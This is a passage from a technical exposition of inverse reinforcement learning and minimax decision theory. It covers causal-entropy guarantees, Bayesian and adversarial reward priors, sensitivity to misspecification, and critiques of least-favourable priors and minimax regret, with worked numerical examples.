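The soft Bellman equations provide a short proof. Without discounting, the log loss on an action is

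−log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(sₜ) − w·f(sₜ, aₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)],

where V is the soft value, with no value left after the last step. When we add up the steps and average over the demonstrator's behaviour, each expected V cancels the next one. What remains is

V(s₀) − w·F,

where s₀ is the starting state. Every behaviour with features F therefore produces the same expected log loss, so the forecast is an equaliser. It is also the best possible forecast of a demonstrator who really follows that policy, and these two properties make it minimax. In the model with minutes alone, the loss is 0.901 nats per trip for every driver who averages 15 minutes.

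Here, nature chooses only the demonstrator's behaviour. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are known and uses no prior over rewards. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) adapts the result to a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) changes the entropy formula and obtains a guarantee for a loss changed to match.

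A policy whose expected features match the demonstrator's has the same expected reward as the demonstrator under any reward function that is linear in the features. Among such policies, the one with the most causal entropy also has the smallest worst-case log loss when used to predict the demonstrator's actions. In practice, the demonstrator's expected features are estimated from a finite sample, so both guarantees hold only approximately.

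Neither guarantee ensures good decisions if the features leave out something important. Suppose the driver's 10-minute road floods on 30 percent of days, and she uses it on all the other days. A model whose only feature is travel time treats her detours as random. It matches her average of 15 minutes and has the guaranteed log loss, but a car that chose routes by sampling from it would take the flooded road on 62 percent of flood days. A planner that maximised the inferred reward would take it on every flood day.

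That planner also falls outside the guarantee of equal reward, which applies to the random policy that matches the features, not to a policy that maximises the inferred reward. In one test, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five noisy flights from a simulated helicopter trying to hover, and inferred the costs the pilot seemed to be minimising. A controller that minimised those costs did at least as well as the noisy flights, and often better. They attribute this to the quadratic form of the costs, so it need not happen in other problems. The maximum-margin method did poorly because no costs would have made the noisy flights optimal.

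### Priors over rewards

Ziebart's method uses Jaynes's principle to produce a spread-out distribution over behaviour, along with one set of reward weights. It does not put a maximum-entropy prior on rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant that maximises the entropy of a distribution over deterministic policies, which is still a distribution over behaviour.

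Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning puts a prior on reward functions and multiplies each one's prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under it, then normalizes to get a posterior distribution. A uniform prior is the obvious default. Suppose the driver takes the 10-minute route on all three observed trips. The maximum-entropy method then has no finite solution, because a larger penalty on minutes always fits better. A Bayesian who uses the same exponential model of her choices and gives equal prior probability to weights of 0, −0.05, −0.1 and −0.2 per minute obtains posterior probabilities of 0.03, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.59. Averaging the model's predictions over this posterior gives a 75 percent chance that she takes the same route again.

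Unlike a single estimate, the posterior shows how much remains uncertain. But the prediction depends on the list of candidate weights. If the Bayesian adds a weight of −0.5 and keeps the prior uniform, the prediction rises from 75 to 87 percent. This is the cube factory problem again, since nothing in the driver's behaviour determines which scale or range of weights should have a uniform prior. A least favourable prior would also depend on what the observer plans to do with the answer.

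Computation is a further obstacle. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments, whereas methods based on causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots.

### An adversary who chooses the reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, let an adversary choose the reward weights. They assume that every feature is desirable, so the weights are non-negative, and scale them to add up to 1. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, to maximise

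min over w of (w·F − w·F_E),

where F lists the apprentice's expected features and F_E the expert's. This is the apprentice's worst-case advantage over the expert.

For example, suppose a motorway scores 1 for speed and 0 for scenery, a coast road scores 0 and 1, and a valley road scores 0.6 on both. An expert who takes them on 40, 40 and 20 percent of trips averages 0.52 on each feature. A maximum-entropy imitator must copy those proportions, because no other mixture has the same averages. Syed and Schapire's apprentice always takes the valley road, whose weighted score is 0.08 higher than the expert's average for every allowed choice of weights.

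The value of this game is never negative, because an apprentice who knew the weights could follow an optimal policy, and by the minimax theorem the apprentice can guarantee the same value when it has to move first. Abbeel and Ng's imitator performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert is poor, whereas this guarantee does not limit how much the apprentice can outperform the expert.

The advantage comes from the assumption about which features are desirable. If the expert dislikes scenery and cares about nothing else, the valley road scores −0.6, compared with −0.52 for the expert's own mixture. An analyst who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. The apprentice then has to match the expert to avoid doing worse under one of the two.

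The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as a prior over k environments, each of which rewards just one of the k features. Nature chooses this prior, which makes the game close to minimax-Bayes decision making. However, the benchmark is the expert rather than the best policy for each environment, and the apprentice never sees rewards, so it cannot learn which environment it is in.

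Syed and Schapire solve the game by applying multiplicative weights to Nature's features instead of the agent's policies. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm moves weight towards features on which that policy does badly compared with the expert. The final policy is one of these policies, chosen at random. Weighting features avoids the need to list every policy, which was the main obstacle for Androulakis and Dimitrakakis. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples it.

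The method also works without an expert. The apprentice then maximises its worst-case reward, min over w of w·F, and in the example it again takes the valley road. But without a benchmark, the problem with raw losses returns, because Nature can put all the weight on a feature where every policy scores zero.

### When the demonstrator doesn't fit the model

Ziebart's method and Bayesian inference both interpret actions through a model of how the demonstrator chooses. A wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it leads to the right behaviour, but not for learning what a person values. Skalse and Abate (2024) study the latter use in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If the demonstrator maximises reward plus causal entropy, and the observer knows her whole policy, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate conclude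 that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

A wrong discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose a person is indifferent between an apple now and a cake in 50 steps. If her discount factor is 0.95 per step, the cake is worth about 13 apples to her. An observer who assumes 0.99 will conclude that it is worth only 1.65. Skalse and Abate note in their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that most methods assume a constant discount factor, while evidence from the behavioural sciences suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls over time. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

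*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two less harmful errors, where the demonstrator is more or less random than the observer assumes, or is slightly mistaken about the task. Misjudging the randomness only rescales the reward. If the driver's temperature is 2 instead of the assumed 1, her true weights are twice the inferred ones, but they rank the routes in the same order. For small errors of these kinds, the paper proves that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. The result requires her behaviour to be optimal for some nearby reward with an entropy bonus.

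A missing feature may also harm predictions only slightly. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) simulates an entropy-regularised game in which each player has ten actions and the payoffs depend on five features, but gives the estimator only four of them. Its predictions of the players' behaviour still improve as the sample grows. The estimated weights also approach the best approximation that four features allow, but the test does not measure how close that approximation is to the true rewards.

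Good predictions of behaviour are weak evidence about rewards. As the previous section explained, training on the reward log π(a|s) returns the policy π, so a causal-entropy model with a flexible enough reward function can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behaviour still implies a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own.

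Better demonstrations may help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features the first demonstrations left unclear and asks the person to focus on them in new demonstrations. It then treats each set of demonstrations as reliable only about the features the person was focusing on, whereas standard methods treat all demonstrations as equally informative.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) addresses a different mismatch, in which the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's policy. It seeks a policy that performs well under every reward function in a given class, much as Syed and Schapire did, so it does not need to identify which of those rewards the expert was pursuing.

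## Objections to worst-case priors, and compromises with a fixed prior

Someone who distrusts the uniform prior can instead use the least favourable one, which comes with a minimax policy and requires no opinion about which environments are likely. Critics have raised several objections to this choice, most of which are stronger against the prior as a statement of belief than against the policy it supports.

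### A prior that fits only one problem

The least favourable prior changes with the loss, the amount of data and the available policies, as the coin examples showed. Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues (2023), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR*, warn that intuition cannot predict it and that nothing learned about it in one problem carries over to another. Sometimes no least favourable prior exists. If a normal mean can be any number, for example, spreading a prior more widely can always make it slightly worse for the decision maker.

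The least favourable prior is a poor statement of belief. For 10,000 coin tosses under squared error, it is Beta(50, 50). Someone who adopted this prior and then saw ten heads in ten tosses would estimate the chance of heads at 60/110, or about 0.55, compared with 0.92 under the uniform prior.

A defender of minimax can accept all this. The least favourable prior is Nature's move in one particular game, and its purpose is to prove that no policy has a better guarantee than the minimax policy. The objection is a reason not to use that prior in a different problem, but it doesn't count against the minimax policy in the original game.

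The same distinction applies to the complaint that least favourable priors need not be unique. With four tosses, the uniform prior and a prior on three coins are both least favourable. After four heads, both give an estimate of 5/6, but the probability that the coin's chance of heads exceeds 0.9 is 41 percent under the uniform prior and zero under the other. The estimate is safe because, if the game has a value, a minimax policy is a Bayes policy against every least favourable prior. However, neither prior gives a reliable probability that the coin is strongly biased.

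### Unlikely disasters

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that the minimax rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation and ignores evidence about which states are plausible. Minimizing the maximum regret instead removes part of the problem, because regret leaves out costs that the decision cannot affect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of a hydrogen heating network, whose cost should not influence how much electricity generating capacity a planner chooses to build.

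But regret still gives an improbable scenario as much influence as a probable one. Anderson and Zachary also prove that if the decision consists of n numbers and the costs are suitably convex, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. A planner choosing a single capacity figure could prepare a hundred scenarios and find that only two matter, and picking those two can be as arbitrary as picking probabilities.

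However, guarding against the worst case can add little to the average cost. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret led to 0.329. A Bayesian who knows that the scenarios are equally likely would average 0.325, so guarding against regret raises the average by only about 1 percent. This test favours the worst-case methods, though, because ignoring probabilities should do least harm when they are equal.

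### Adding a third option

Regret compares an act with the best one available, so it depends on the other available acts. Suppose the decision maker must choose between acts A and B without randomising, and someone adds an act E, which gains 3 in environment 1 and loses 40 in environment 2.

| Act | Losses | Regrets without E | Worst regret without E | Regrets with E | Worst regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
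| A | 0, 30 | 0, 10 | 10 | 3, 10 | 10 |
| B | 9, 20 | 9, 0 | 9 | 12, 0 | 12 |
| E | −3, 40 | | | 0, 20 | 20 |

Adding E changes the minimax-regret choice from B to A, although nobody would choose E itself. Randomising softens the reversal without removing it, since the mixture that equalises regret across the two environments now gives A probability 12/19 instead of 9/19. The least favourable prior stays at 10/19 because E adds the same 3 to the regrets of A and B in environment 1.

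Minimax regret can be manipulated by adding or withdrawing options. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable rival can make it the minimax-regret choice. Their practical case is Britain's National Grid, which has used minimax regret to help decide each year which network projects to start. In one of their examples, the rule approves only project Y when X, Y and Z are under consideration, but approves both X and Y when only those two are. Removing Z changes the decision even though the rule would not have approved Z and the projects' costs are independent of each other.

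Pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle. Suppose three acts have losses (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) across three environments. If only the first two acts are available, their worst regrets are 2 and 3, so the first is better. Likewise, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

Combining the regrets in some other way does not help. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, choosing by any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed prior, provided that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. Irrelevant options don't affect minimax loss either, but it brings back the problem of the expensive hydrogen network.

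This dependence has limits. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret cannot produce the decoy effect from marketing, in which a plainly inferior product makes a similar one more attractive. A new option can change the existing regrets only if it is the best one in some environment, as E is in environment 1. In reinforcement learning, the benchmark is usually the best of all possible policies for the true MDP, so adding an option requires changing the MDP. The objection is strongest when people with a stake in the decision draw up the list of options.

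### Updating a least favourable prior

A minimax policy specifies in advance how to respond to every result, but a decision maker who has seen the result may no longer want to follow it. Lim and Park prove in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the action the minimax policy prescribes is a Bayes act under the posterior from a least favourable prior, for every result except those to which the prior gave no probability. The policy is therefore consistent with the prior, but the posterior can still be absurd.

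Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each patient in a trial gets an old treatment or a new one. The minimax-regret rule is to adopt the new treatment if its successes plus the old treatment's failures exceed half the number of patients. Lim and Park take an example from Jörg Stoye in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover with the old treatment and 99 of 100 with the new one. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, which is less than 550, so the rule is to keep the old treatment.

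Every least favourable prior for this problem puts all its probability on success rates that differ by about 0.023, and no data can change that. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02. One of these priors gives one treatment a success rate of about 0.511 and the other about 0.489, with either treatment equally likely to be the better one. Under this prior, the posterior probability that the new treatment is better is still only 48 percent.

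Lim and Park also found this conflict in real data with milder imbalances than the 1,100-patient split, which a defender could say fair coins would practically never produce. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues had told some men in Saudi Arabia how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered both informed and uninformed men the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men accepted, compared with 1 of 16 others, a difference with a one-sided p-value of 0.041. The rule adds the 7 informed men who accepted to the 15 uninformed men who refused, and because the total of 22 is less than half of 46, it recommends withholding the information. This happens because every refusal by an informed man counts against informing people, and the subgroup happened to contain more informed men. Lim and Park found 18 such subgroups, 2 of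 them significant at the 5 percent level and 16 only at the 10 percent level. Because they searched many overlapping subgroups, the count shows that the conflict occurs in practice but not how often.

Updating a whole set of priors can be worse. Suppose Nature may give environment 1 any probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in the game with A and B, and a free test identifies the environment correctly 90 percent of the time. A decision maker who plans before the test will almost always follow its result, and the worst-case expected regret is about 0.99. After the test, the updated probability of environment 1 ranges from 0.32 to 0.99 if the test indicates environment 1, and from 0.01 to 0.68 if it indicates environment 2. Both ranges contain 10/19, so someone who solves the game afresh after the test plays A with probability 9/19 whichever result appears, and faces an expected regret of 4.74.

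Lim and Park propose choosing the post-data criterion first. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible result and specifies a set of distributions over states for it, such as all those confined to a confidence interval. The chosen policy minimises the average, over results, of the worst-case expected regret within each result's set. Each result contributes a separate term, so the plan that is best before seeing the data is also best after every result. In the treatment problem, with a symmetric confidence interval, this means adopting whichever treatment had the higher success rate, which resolves all 18 conflicts.

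The drawback is that the guarantee no longer covers every environment. Consistency also does not ensure a sensible decision. If the sets are the two ranges from the example with the test, the consistent plan is to ignore the test from the start.

### Restricting Nature to a set of priors

Gamma-minimax, which Herbert Robbins proposed in the 1950s, limits Nature to a set of priors that the decision maker finds plausible. The solution is the Bayes policy if the set contains a single prior and the minimax policy if it contains every prior. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners construct extreme variants around a few core scenarios and require each variant to be less likely than its core scenario. Vimalajeewa and colleagues use Gamma-minimax to remove noise from signals whose total energy has a known limit. Their method shrinks the noisy measurements towards zero and suits signals that are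 weak compared with the noise.

Restricting the priors Nature can choose may have less effect than it seems. In the game with A and B, if Nature must choose a probability for environment 1 between 0.4 and 0.5, the best policy is always B. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, it includes the least favourable prior, 10/19, and the solution is the same mixture as with no restriction. In general, a restriction lowers the value of the game only if the restriction excludes every least favourable prior.

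Choices can also depend on the menu when the criterion is regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example with a set of priors in which three of four acts tie for best, but when one of the three is removed, only one of the other two is still best. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) weights the priors in the set, so that a barely plausible prior counts for less than a highly plausible one.

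### A cap on the worst case

Another compromise is to minimise expected loss under a chosen prior, subject to a cap on the worst-case risk. Koenker and Gu (2026) explain in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes* that Hodges and Lehmann proposed this in 1952. The resulting policy is now called the restricted Bayes rule.

With a uniform prior over the two environments and a cap c on regret between 4.74 and 9, the agent plays A with probability 1 − c/9. A cap of 6 gives A a probability of 1/3, which lowers worst-case regret from 9 to 6 and raises expected regret from 4.5 to 4.67. Expected regret therefore rises by about 0.056 for each unit cut from worst-case regret. For acts C and D, whose regrets are 4 and 1, it rises by 1.5 per unit. Someone who mostly trusts the uniform prior would probably accept the first trade-off but not the second.

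Hodges and Lehmann showed that their rule is also a Gamma-minimax rule. Nature must use a prior of the form

(1 − ε) × (chosen prior) + ε × (any prior),

where ε depends on the cap. The match is not always one-to-one. In the game with A and B, every cap between 4.74 and 9 corresponds to ε = 1/19, because at that value all the mixtures in question have the same worst-case expected regret.

The approach is particularly useful when the parameter has no bounds. Suppose X is θ plus normal noise of variance 1, and θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayes estimate, X/2, has an average squared error of 0.5 under the prior, but its risk at a given θ is (1 + θ²)/4, which grows without limit. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a rule that uses X/2 when X is small but never moves the estimate more than a fixed amount from X. If that amount is 1, the risk never exceeds 2, and the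 average squared error under the prior rises only to about 0.528.

The exact restricted Bayes rule does at least as well under the same cap, but James Berger called such rules very difficult to determine and messy to work with. Koenker and Gu report that modern convex optimisation makes them quite tractable. For a prior that puts probability 1/2 on each of θ = −2 and θ = 2, with ε = 0.2, they find a worst-case risk of about 1.67, whereas the ordinary Bayes estimate has unbounded risk. Nature's added prior consists of isolated points, one at zero and the others beyond ±2, whose probabilities fall off roughly exponentially.

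### Charging Nature for extreme priors

Nature can also be free to choose any prior but pay for departing from a reference prior β₀. Let R(μ) be a policy's regret in environment μ, and let τ be the weight of the penalty. Nature chooses β to maximise

Σ β(μ) R(μ) − τ KL(β, β₀).

This has the same form as the one-step problem of an agent with a reference policy, with regret in place of reward. The same derivation gives Nature's best prior,

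β*(μ) = β₀(μ) exp(R(μ)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ β₀(μ) exp(R(μ)/τ),

and a value of τ log Z. Nature therefore shifts probability exponentially towards environments with high regret, and the agent must minimise

τ log Σ β₀(μ) exp(R(μ)/τ).

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for someone who chooses a distribution to minimise loss plus a KL penalty.

When τ is very large, exp(R/τ) is close to 1 + R/τ, and the expression approaches Σ β₀(μ) R(μ), the ordinary Bayesian regret. When τ is close to zero, the largest regret dominates the sum. The expression lies between max R + τ log β₀(μ′) and max R, where μ′ is the worst environment, so it approaches the worst-case regret as τ goes to zero. Environments with zero probability under β₀ don't affect the expression at any τ.

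In the game with A and B and a uniform reference prior, let q again be the probability of A. Setting the derivative to zero gives

9 exp(9(1 − q)/τ) = 10 exp(10q/τ), so q = (9 − τ log(10/9))/19,

until q reaches zero at a penalty weight of about 85.

| Penalty weight τ | Probability of A | Nature's probability of environment 1 | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Expected regret, uniform prior |
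|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.474 | 0.526 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0.418 | 0.526 | 5.24 | 4.18 | 4.71 |
| 50 | 0.196 | 0.526 | 7.23 | 1.96 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.522 | 9 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Infinite (limit) | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 4.50 |

The mixture changes, but Nature's prior stays at 10/19 as long as the agent mixes, because the agent will mix only if both acts have the same expected regret.

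With a uniform reference prior, the KL penalty is again an entropy bonus apart from a constant, this time for Nature. As its weight grows from zero, Nature's choice moves from the least favourable prior to the maximum-entropy prior. A larger weight therefore brings the agent back to the deterministic Bayes act, whereas a larger weight on the policy's entropy makes the agent more random. In the problem with 100 environments, an entropy term on the policy left a regret of at least 25 in the first environment at every temperature. An entropy term on the prior with a weight of 10 reduces that regret to about 7.7, and as the weight falls to zero the regret approaches the minimax value of 0.98. Unlike the adversary who alters rewards, Nature here can only reweight environments already on the list.

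The agent's objective can also be interpreted as that of a Bayesian who fully trusts the reference prior but strongly dislikes large regrets, because minimising it is equivalent to minimising the average of exp(R/τ) under that prior. Anderson and Zachary describe the same limit for costs, where extreme risk aversion turns expected utility into minimax. An observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it doubts its prior or strongly dislikes large regrets.

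Watson and Holmes set a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, following work in macroeconomics by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. In the game with A and B, moving the prior from uniform to 10/19 takes a KL divergence of only 0.0014 nats. With a smaller limit the solution is always to choose B, and with a larger one it is the full minimax mixture, so the solution changes abruptly with a hard limit but gradually with a penalty. The calculation is simple even for complicated models. The method in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) takes random draws from the posterior, calculates the loss of a proposed action for each, and reweights the draws by an exponential of the loss.

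*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that this worst-case distribution depends on both the action and the data, so it can be determined only after both are known. It also asks why someone who finds the worst case after seeing part of the data, and then observes the rest, should reach the same answer as someone who waits for all of it. The first objection matters less at a saddle point, where the chosen policy is optimal under a single prior. The second is the same problem as the ignored test, and a KL penalty does not remove it.

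### Bayesimax priors

Vangala, by contrast, keeps the least favourable prior as a general-purpose default, but calculates it for one standard game. After seeing the data, a player announces a prior. A referee updates it on the data and scores the player by the log loss of the resulting posterior at the true parameter. A Bayesian does best by announcing her own prior. The least favourable prior is therefore the one that maximises H(θ|X), the expected uncertainty about θ that remains after seeing the data. Vangala calls it the Bayesimax prior.

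Fixing the game answers the objection that the prior changes with each decision maker's loss, but the prior still changes with the sample size. For a coin, the Bayesimax prior is nearly uniform for one toss and about Beta(5.53, 5.53) for 100, close to the Beta(5, 5) that is least favourable under squared error. After 2 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate is 6.8 percent under the Bayesimax prior and 2.9 percent under the uniform prior. In large samples, the Bayesimax prior is the reverse of Jeffreys' prior, since it favours parameter values about which the data are least informative.

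Vangala acknowledges that other scoring rules may give other priors, that a Bayesimax prior may not exist, and that the answer can change with the choice of variable, as in the cube factory problem. He also says that OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking worked out proofs of key results and wrote the first full draft, which he then revised.

Another weakness of the coin example is that the search covered only Beta priors, and the prior it found is not least favourable among all priors. Under Beta(5.53, 5.53), the posterior density at θ = 0 is zero after any number of tails, so the player's log loss is infinite if the coin never lands heads. A minimax player would have to keep some density at θ = 0.
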